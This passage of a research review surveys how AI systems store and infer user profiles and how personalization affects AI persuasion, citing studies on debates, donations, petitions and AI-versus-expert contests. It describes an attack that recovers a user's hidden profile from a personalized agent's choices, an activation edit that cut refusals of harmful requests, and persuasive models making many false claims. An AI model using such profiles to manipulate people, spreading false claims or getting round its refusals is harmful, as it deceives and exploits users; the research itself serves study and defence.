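Some of this growth came from the instructions, which barred the models from removing an entry unless a new message directly contradicted it. But the models didn't make even the corrections that the instructions allowed. In round 2, GPT-5.5 recorded that one person had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept the entry after round 7, when that person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because of a contradiction. The pilot covered only two people, so it can't show how often models would keep contradicted inferences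 about real users.

### Why a false profile can do harm

Errors in a person's profile protect them to some extent, because a manipulator who relies on it is more likely to choose the wrong approach. But errors can also harm people. Suppose a lender's chatbot has wrongly recorded that a customer is desperate for money. It may press an expensive loan on him every time he logs in, and even if he never takes it, he may not see the cheaper products it offers other customers. He can't easily correct the error, because he sees the offers but not the note that prompted them.

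A profile can also change how much help someone gets. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested Claude with 280 user identities, supplied through an email address and memory files, as they might be in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. On borderline requests, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes, Claude Sonnet 5 was suspicious 14 percentage points more often when the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI, than when the user appeared to be an ordinary member of the public. It also gave her substantive help 13 points less often. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, it was suspicious 7 points less often. The requests were the same and the identities were false, so information about the user was enough to change the answers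 even when it was wrong.

Choi and colleagues worry that a chatbot could conclude that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. A stored profile could carry such a mistake from one conversation to the next.

### Recovering a profile from an agent's choices

Outsiders may be able to work out part of a user's profile without seeing the notes. This is a particular risk with AI agents, which deal with strangers when they book, buy and negotiate for a user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for someone in the position of a service provider, who can send the agent ordinary requests but cannot access the user's account.

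The attacker looks for choices the agent made that the request left open. If an agent suggests only vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, the user may be vegetarian, or the agent may just have information on a lot of vegetarian restaurants. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the pattern holds, and then asks the agent to arrange catering. A vegetarian menu makes the first explanation more likely, and a meat-heavy one makes it less likely. The attacker keeps only conclusions that have enough support and no contradictions.

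Across four sets of tests, the attack scored more than six times as high as the best alternative, although this ratio doesn't show how complete the recovered profiles were. It also worked on three commercial memory services and on OpenClaw, a personal agent. Defences that filtered each response separately left much of the information recoverable. Stricter controls that accounted for earlier requests worked better but made the agent less useful, because a good personal agent has to act on what it knows.

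### Does the information affect the answers?

A probe can show that a network contains a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. Viégas gave the example of the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", which leads a probe to classify the user as wealthy. The network may represent the user as wealthy, or the probe may only have picked up the association between the word "Rolls-Royce" and wealth.

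Some of the information a model stores about its user has little effect on its responses, even when it is accurate. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes probes for the user's age group in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. When a user of a different age took over the conversation, the probes' reading usually changed within about one turn, but the model was poor at acknowledging the change or acting on it. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found that a decoder could often read an attribute from the activations of a single middle layer, but they could steer the model reliably only with a decoder that used every layer.

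To show that stored information affects a model's answers, researchers have to change the information and see whether the answers change too. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up from the Harvard group, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how clues about a user changed the network's representation of that user, and how changing the representation affected the output. They found an effect in every model they tested.

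Steering can push a network harder than any real message would, so removing a signal is in some ways a better test. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared matched conversations with and without a demographic clue in five models. Changes in an internal signal tracked changes in the models' recommendations, with correlations as high as 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the clue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. But whether removing one trait's influence disturbed another's depended heavily on the model and the trait.

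Holmov and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation of the user's intentions. Shifting it from adversarial toward benign cut refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Editing the representation of the user's gender had about as much effect as a random edit of the same size. However, the direction they edited for intentions may partly represent how harmful a text sounds, whoever wrote it. Hostility, distrust of AI and bad intentions all lay along nearly the same direction in the network, and more than half of the conversations used to find it were adversarial prompts.

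The networks of most commercial models are private, so outsiders can't run such experiments on them and can only compare the models' answers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put a sport the user liked into GPT-5's instructions, as if it came from memory, and asked the model to recommend one of two careers. GPT-5 chose the stereotypically male career 82.7% of the time when the sport was associated with men and 62.5% of the time when it was associated with women. When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more information. The sport influenced the advice, but GPT-5 may have linked sports to careers directly, without inferring the user's gender.

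The model's written reasoning doesn't help much to decide between such explanations. Zhong and colleagues found that the user's identity appeared in less than 3% of the latest GPT and Claude models' reasoning, even where it measurably changed their answers.

The same uncertainty applies to saved memories. Li and colleagues point out that a system may never retrieve a stored preference, or may retrieve it without changing the response. A user who finds "fear of failure" among ChatGPT's notes knows that the company has stored it, but not whether it affects the advice. To find out, the user would have to ask the same questions many times with and without the note, and compare the answers.

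## Experiments that give the model a profile of the person it is persuading

Finding "fear of failure" in someone's saved memories helps a manipulator only if it leads to a message that persuades that person better than the one the manipulator would otherwise have sent. Researchers can measure this benefit by randomly assigning people to two groups and having the same model try to persuade both, giving it a profile of each person in only one group. If one group is persuaded more than the other, the profiles are probably the reason.

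In these experiments, the effect of giving the model a profile has ranged from a large gain in persuasiveness to a loss. In the largest experiment, personalisation added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. But the models were persuasive without it, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can be more persuasive than even experts.

### Advertisements and debates

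Some of the best-known evidence for tailoring comes from experiments by Matz and colleagues (2024), which Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Tailored to you*. ChatGPT wrote messages to match people's personality or politics, and people found these more persuasive than messages that didn't match. The prompts were very simple. One asked for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for one aimed at a reserved, quiet person. The more extraverted the participants were, the more they preferred the version written for extraverts.

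Matz and colleagues also asked how much people would pay. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for a weekend in Rome to suit each person's most pronounced trait. On a scale that went up to $2,000, people who read it said they would spend $117 more than people who read a generic advertisement. The same method made no significant difference for Nike shoes. Across all the experiments, none of which required anyone to buy anything, matched messages did significantly better in 20 of 33 tests.

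*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in 2025 by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, tested personalized persuasion in live debates. Each of 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

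The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no profile of the participant. It shows the change in the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side. The 95% interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +22% | −16% to +77% |
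| Human with a profile | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The 81% compares GPT-4 with human opponents, so it combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it a profile. Comparing GPT-4 with and without a profile isolates the second effect. Salvi and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. They don't give its size in the main text, but dividing 1.81 by 1.22 suggests that the profile raised the odds by about 49%.

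An increase in odds also sounds larger than the same increase expressed as a probability. If two opponents are equally persuasive, each has 1 to 1 odds of beating the other. Raising those odds by 81% makes them 1.81 to 1, which is a probability of 64% (1.81 ÷ 2.81). GPT-4 with a profile therefore beat human opponents in 64% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. By the same calculation, it would beat GPT-4 without a profile about 60% of the time.

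That would still be a substantial gain from six facts that many companies hold about their customers. Human opponents with the same facts did no better than those without them, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use them. GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without a profile, so Salvi and colleagues suspect it used the profile to choose which issues to raise. In the debate on uniforms, for example, it might have mentioned the cost of clothes to an unemployed person.

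### The largest test

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a much bigger experiment that found a much smaller gain. It analysed more than 91,000 conversations in which one of 19 models tried to change a British adult's mind about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

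The researchers tried three ways of personalising. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. They trained others on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine further facts about the person, such as age, gender and party. They also trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict from all this information how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

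Without personalisation, the models moved people by 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The effect is probably real, but it made the models only about 5% more persuasive. Several other changes that the researchers tested or estimated had larger effects.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
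| Personalising | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to supply information | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

General knowledge of psychology didn't help much either, at least in the form of well-known techniques. The researchers told models either to use one of several strategies or simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two of the strategies depend on understanding the listener. In moral reframing, the persuader presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Both did significantly worse than the simple instruction. Hackenburg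 and colleagues note that these techniques might work better for human persuaders, if people think AI lacks empathy.

The models without a profile could still learn about participants from their replies. A model that learns during a conversation that someone runs a small shop can use that fact without a profile. Adapting in this way may explain some of the extra persuasion from conversation, though a conversation also gives the model more time and room for arguments. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation, and knowing the individual may increase persuasion by more than that.

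*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) also found little gain from tailoring. This smaller study may have been too small to detect modest differences, since it also found little gain from conversation, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear gain.

### Many claims, some of them false

The most effective instruction was to persuade people with facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more of these claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

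By this estimate, two extra claims would increase persuasion more than a profile would. The researchers randomly assigned strategies, not numbers of claims, so the estimate doesn't prove that adding a claim to a conversation would change someone's mind. A strategy that produces more claims might also make the model sound more confident. But training and instructions that increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of claims, which fits the idea that the claims caused much of the increase in persuasion.

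Many of the claims were false. An AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' judged 81% of them accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to use information and 78% under the other instructions. Telling it to use information also raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, so a listener would hear nine or ten false claims instead of about two.

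The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A model that has to produce a lot of evidence quickly may run out of good evidence. False claims can still count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which includes misrepresenting information, and this kind of manipulation requires no knowledge of the victim.

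Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, instructions, training and personalisation. Such a system would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

### When tailoring backfires

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested tailored appeals with real money. Each participant read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities, and could give any part of a ten-cent bonus to the charities or keep it. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, and others were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. The rest were tailored to someone unlike the participant, so an older, religious, right-wing man might see an appeal meant for a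 young, secular, left-wing woman.

In a first experiment with 658 Americans, correctly tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts did worse. In a repeat with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain over a generic post was about a quarter of a cent. This doesn't show that tailoring made people more generous overall, since the six charities were competing for the same bonus.

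Tailoring helped only in the repeat. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts, so a better AI can't explain the difference, but the human writers had changed. Behavioural science students and graduates wrote the human posts in the first experiment, while in the repeat ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize. Their knowledge of their own group may have helped, but the difference could also be chance.

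The AI's posts were least persuasive when they were tailored to the wrong profile. In the repeat, participants rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's generic posts at an average of 4.94 out of 7, its correctly tailored posts at 4.93, and its wrongly tailored posts at 4.55. So a manipulator with a bad profile may do worse than one with no profile. But the wrong profiles in this test usually differed from the participant in every respect, and an ordinary mistake, such as getting only someone's religion wrong, would probably reduce persuasiveness less.

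Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found in *Personalized to Persuade* that accurate tailoring can also backfire. They asked 407 British participants to imagine a city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside in case the project went wrong. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some participants it explained them through the person's work, studies or hobbies. A nurse, for example, might have read a comparison with hospital monitors. For some it was also warm, using praise and emojis.

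The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made the drop about 7 points smaller, and so did warmth alone. An assistant that was both tailored and warm reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. The differences in confidence had no detectable effect on decisions. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

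Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring may have diluted the arguments by adding about 21 words unrelated to the budget, and that it may also have made people notice that the assistant was trying to persuade them. They didn't test either explanation, and dilution doesn't explain why the extra words did no harm when the assistant was warm. This assistant could use what it knew about each person only to illustrate fixed arguments, whereas GPT-4 may have chosen different arguments for each person in the debates.

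### Why the results disagree

Thin profiles might explain some of the weak results. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to someone's age or opinions won't help if that person doesn't care much about them, and that personality or moral values should work better. But experiments with fuller profiles didn't consistently find larger gains. In the debates, six demographic facts were enough to make the model more persuasive, while in the largest test, models given people's own explanations of their views gained little. Similarly, in the earlier experiments with digital twins, hundreds of answers about a person hardly improved predictions of how that person would react to something new. Personality scores might still help, since the largest test didn't include them.

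The effect of tailoring also doesn't seem to depend much on whether the model sends a single message or holds a conversation. Tailoring helped in single advertisements and in debates, did little in long political conversations, and had mixed results in donation posts of at most 280 characters.

Differences in what researchers measured explain more of the disagreement. People's ratings of a message don't always match its effect on them. In one of the experiments by Matz and colleagues, where each participant saw only one version of an advertisement, people rated matched advertisements as more effective but were not willing to pay significantly more. In the repeat of the donation experiment, tailoring raised more money across all the posts, even though GPT-4.5's tailored posts got the same ratings as its generic ones. A manipulator who chose messages by their ratings might therefore miss the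 most persuasive ones.

Many of the positive results also come from comparisons that favour tailoring. Most of the tests by Matz and colleagues compared a message that matched the reader with one written for a different type of person, such as an advertisement for extraverts with one for introverts. The difference between the two combines the benefit of a good match with the harm of a bad one. In the donation experiment, GPT-4.5's correctly tailored posts were rated 0.38 points higher than its wrongly tailored ones, but no higher than its generic posts. Comparing only the matched and mismatched posts would have misleadingly suggested that tailoring worked well.

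Other studies had no untailored version for comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every chatbot tailored its answers. A later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but when Lin and colleagues added a group that received untailored answers in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference. Yazan and colleagues also object that a study by Costello and colleagues presented personalisation as persuasive although every conversation meant to persuade was personalised.

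The debates included GPT-4 without a profile, but its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage. When a model can say so little, choosing the right issue for the listener may matter a great deal. A model with nine minutes can raise many issues and find out which ones the listener cares about. This could explain why a profile helped more in the debates, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation by varying the length of the replies.

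Chance probably also explains part of the disagreement. Suppose that among people who start with the same opinion, ratings after a conversation have a standard deviation of 20 points. In an experiment with 150 people in each group, the gap between groups would then have to be at least about 4.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain from a profile were 0.43 points, most experiments of that size would find no significant gain, and the few that did would overestimate it at least tenfold. To have an 80% chance of detecting the true gain, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group.

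The comparison between GPT-4 with and without a profile rested on about 150 debates of each kind, and the result only just reached statistical significance. The result could still be true, and the two experiments differed in model, country and format, but a repeat would probably find a smaller gain. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate is much more reliable for political conversations of the kind they studied.

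### Bodily signals and repeated conversations

A profile contains fixed facts, but a watch or headset can show how someone is reacting from moment to moment. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual reality headsets while a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot argued against their opinions. In two of each person's four conversations, the chatbot secretly or openly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

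While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't, and their opinions changed more when it had the data. Across all four conversations, the data was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points toward the chatbot's position on a scale from 1 to 7. That is equivalent to 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 20 times the gain from personalisation in the largest test. However, because there were so few participants, the 95% interval runs from about 1 point to about 18 on the 100-point scale.

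When Wei and colleagues gave the chatbot the readings, they also told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It then asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68% of its replies instead of 92%. This more assertive style might be more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate.

A preliminary test gives some evidence that the readings mattered. When the chatbot had both the readings and the instruction to use them, judges saw signs of it adapting to emotion in nearly every case, compared with 15% when it had only the instruction. But the judges could tell only that the replies had changed, not whether the chatbot had read the emotion correctly. Researchers could check this by secretly giving the chatbot another person's readings. If it persuaded just as well, then knowing about the individual was not helping it.

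After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Knowing this may have made people more resistant. They may also have been tired or used to the chatbot by then, because the disclosure always came halfway through.

Over several days, personalisation could have a different effect, making people trust an assistant or confide in it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Depending on their group, the model received no personal information, summaries of their earlier conversations, or a description based on a long questionnaire about their life and personality.

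Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent and useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it. But people with personalised models shared information and responded to advice differently from the rest, and the differences depended on the kind of personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people were more likely to see a chatbot as a friend rather than a tool if it could draw on past chats.

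The results of the five-day study matter for influence because a person who confides in an assistant gives its operator more personal information to use, and a person who sees it as a friend may be readier to take its advice. Personalisation could benefit a company in this way even if it made no single argument more convincing. However, the study did not test whether the model changed anyone's opinions, and five days is too short to show what happens after a year.

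### What 0.43 points would mean for a million people

Suppose a campaign persuades a million people to talk to a chatbot about a referendum. Before the conversations, their support for the proposal averages 41.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25, and everyone above 50 votes yes. About 367,000 people would vote yes. If an untailored conversation raises everyone's support by 8.5 points, that number rises to 500,000. Tailoring the conversations raises support by another 0.43 points and adds about 7,000 yes votes.

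Seven thousand votes could decide a close referendum, and tailoring costs little once the campaign has the data, but the untailored conversations would still win about 19 times as many votes. Both vote totals are too high for a real campaign, because few people would spend nine minutes discussing politics with its chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

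The example assumes that tailoring moves everyone equally, but the same average could come from very different effects on individuals.

| What tailoring does to the million people | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Moves everyone by 0.43 points | 0.43 |
| Moves 10,000 people by 43 points and has no effect on the rest | 0.43 |
| Moves 100,000 people by 10 points, pushes 570,000 away by 1 point and has no effect on the rest | 0.43 |

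A political campaign might not care which of these is true, but a fraudster would much prefer the second. The 10,000 people who move by 43 points could include many victims, while a shift of 0.43 points would probably not persuade anyone to hand over their savings.

Hackenburg and colleagues think their result favours the view that people mostly respond to the same arguments in similar ways, which would leave little to gain from tailoring. But the gain would also be small if people responded very differently and the model couldn't predict how. Suppose a model writes 12 appeals for each person and sends the one it expects to work best. It would gain 0.43 points if its predictions were perfect and the appeals' effects on each person had a standard deviation of 0.26 points. It would gain the same amount if the standard deviation were 2.6 points and its predictions had a correlation of 0.1 with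 the true effects. In the second case, a model with better predictions could gain up to ten times as much.

The people who would be easiest to exploit may also be rare among the participants. Someone who is lonely, in debt or recently bereaved might respond strongly to a message that uses this fact, but their response would barely change an average over political conversations with the general public.

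Knowledge of individuals may be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for choosing what to say. In the largest test, the average conversation moved participants by 9.4 points overall but by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the model's position, partly because they had more room to move. A persuader who knew only whether each person disagreed could raise the average shift by nearly 6 points by approaching those who did, using the same kind of message for all of them. Experiments on tailoring don't measure this advantage because the researchers choose the participants, so the model can use the profile only to decide what to say.

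## Contests between AI and skilled human persuaders

A political campaign or a criminal gang can already hire persuasive people, so the danger from a persuasive AI depends partly on how it compares with those people. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with laypeople, champion debaters and professional fundraisers, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The AI did better than every group. Its lead in changing opinions seems to come mostly from how much it can write in a short time, and much less from insight into the listener.

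### How the researchers chose the opponents

In the first three experiments, participants had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a partner who argued for one of ten British policies, such as raising the state pension age. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed them to rely on facts and evidence, a strategy that had worked best in the largest test of personalisation.

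The first human opponents were 132 ordinary people from an online panel, who earned £12 an hour and had no time to prepare. To find more talented amateurs, the researchers held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations. About a tenth qualified, and 87 of them faced the AI. They earned £24 an hour, plus a bonus of about £8 per conversation that depended on how they did relative to the AI, and had a chance at prizes of up to £1,000.

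The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on the policies everyone would argue about, had three weeks' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research. After they lost, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

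| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching may have been more useful than it looks in the table. The 4.1-point figure comes from comparing the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. By the same comparison, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching, not 4.6. After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

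The researchers also estimated the persuasiveness of each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, because the human average might hide a few exceptional ones. The best fell 4 points short of the AI's average.

When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded.

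### Slowing the AI down

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. To find out whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version that wrote about 51 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. This version had no measurable lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

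The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the human and AI groups, though there were only a handful of groups.

This is evidence against the idea that AI wins arguments because it understands people better than they understand each other. If it did, it should have kept some of its lead when it wrote short replies, because insight can improve a reply without making it longer. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or listening also did no better than the others, so there is little sign that a more psychological approach would have won these arguments.

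But the restriction left the AI less room to respond to people's objections and worries, as well as less room for facts. A 300-word reply can answer three objections and acknowledge a worry, while a 50-word reply may have room for only one of these. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They also felt less well understood, by about 7 points, which may explain some of the lost persuasiveness.

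The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the results. The coached debaters made fewer than five checkable claims per conversation and still tied with an AI that made 12, so each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive. They may have been better at choosing claims that mattered to the listener, which is a kind of insight, or their years of practice may have taught them to present a claim well.

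The researchers told the AI to inform people, and didn't ask it to find out what a listener feared and exploit that fear. Its success shows that AI can beat skilled humans without such tactics, but the study didn't test how persuasive it would be if it used them.

### Finding out what the listener wants

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests insight more directly. In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others believe and want. The study uses a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals.

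In the first version, the target was a simple program with fixed preferences. It initially chose a proposal that the persuader didn't want, and would switch to the persuader's proposal if it was given two particular facts. If it was given all the facts, it would choose a third proposal. The persuader therefore had to ask about the target's information and preferences, reveal the right facts, and withhold the rest.

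OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, succeeded in only 6% of these games, no better than a persuader who revealed facts at random. Humans succeeded in 29%. When the researchers told the persuaders what the target knew and valued, o3's success rate rose to 65%, while the humans' rate was 22%.

In another version, the targets were real people choosing according to their own views. The table shows how often the persuader's proposal won.

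| Persuader | Had to find out the target's views | Received information about them |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Humans | 37% | 54% |

The gap between 43% and 37% could easily be due to chance, but o3 at least kept up with the humans after failing badly against the program. It asked about half as many questions as they did and revealed about twice as many facts. This approach had worked poorly on the program, because one fact too many could make it choose the wrong proposal, but extra facts did less harm with people. People also tended to volunteer what they cared about. So o3 could persuade people without being good at finding out what was in their minds.

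The jump to 94%, however, suggests that o3 could use such information very well once it had it. A stored profile could supply that information. The evidence is thin, because o3 played only 18 games with the information and 23 without it, and the difference was no longer significant when Moore and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding games. The jump is also far larger than the gain of less than half a point from personalisation in political conversations. Such knowledge may help more in the game, because which facts help depends on what the target wants, whereas a good argument about pensions may work on most people.

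Newer models may also be better at this kind of planning. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan a series of actions that would lead others to particular beliefs without talking them into it. For example, an agent might leave some information where others will find it and hide the rest. The best models could do this, but they succeeded more often when the task did not involve deception.

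### Getting people to act

Most fraud requires the victim to do something, such as sending money, so a fraudster has to do more than change the victim's opinion. In the fourth contest, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

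Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gave 6.4 and 17.2 pence.) When participants received another £1 a few months later, the researchers detected no remaining effect on donations.

Claude was told to explain what a donation would achieve, but participants also rated it above the canvassers on six other ways of encouraging people to give, including stirring their emotions and getting them to plan what they would do. The researchers didn't test Claude with slower, shorter replies in this contest, so they can't say whether its lead would have disappeared as it did in the debates.

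Facts may matter less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, reports two experiments on real petitions and donations with 14,779 British adults. In the second experiment, conversations with AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points.

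The best technique, with a gain of 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the others, such as asking for a small commitment before a larger one or getting people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing. General knowledge of psychology therefore seems to help more with getting people to act than with changing their opinions. It still made only a modest difference, since every technique worked and the best beat the worst by 7.5 points. The conversations got signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause, whereas they changed opinions mainly among people who didn't. As in many earlier tests of persuasion, participants had little to lose.

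### Campaign advertisements and older models

Campaigns mostly rely on advertisements, since few can send a champion debater to every voter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared advertisements with AI conversations in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who thought illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI raised it by 20.3 points.

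AI conversations about the minimum wage shifted a net 13.6% of people against an increase, compared with 5.9% for a video advertisement. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used an adjusted estimate of its effect from an earlier study. In both comparisons, people spent longer with the AI than they would have with an advertisement, so the results don't show that the AI's arguments were better.

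The second experiment used newer models and no advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The models ranked in the same order on both issues, although the margins of error were wide.

The results also complicate the explanation that AI persuades by supplying facts, since using more evidence evidently does not always make a model more persuasive. The instruction to use information raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Without that instruction, GPT-5 had often urged people to do something after the chat, such as calling their state representative, and opinions shifted more in conversations with more of this urging. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. However, Chen and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random,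 and a model may be more likely to suggest calling a politician when the listener is already being persuaded.

AI's clear lead over humans is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2025) likewise found that GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts.

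Better models probably explain part of the change, but the tests also changed. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message, where an AI can't benefit from answering instantly. The recent contests used conversations, and researchers told the AI to use the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

### Beyond a paid chat with a stranger

All the contests took place in writing, which may have favoured the AI. The debaters produced 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation they could make several times as many points, while an AI would have to slow down enough for the listener to follow. Canvassers also normally work face to face. The experiments slowed the humans' written replies somewhat, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start a reply while waiting for their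 partner, as a real campaigner could.

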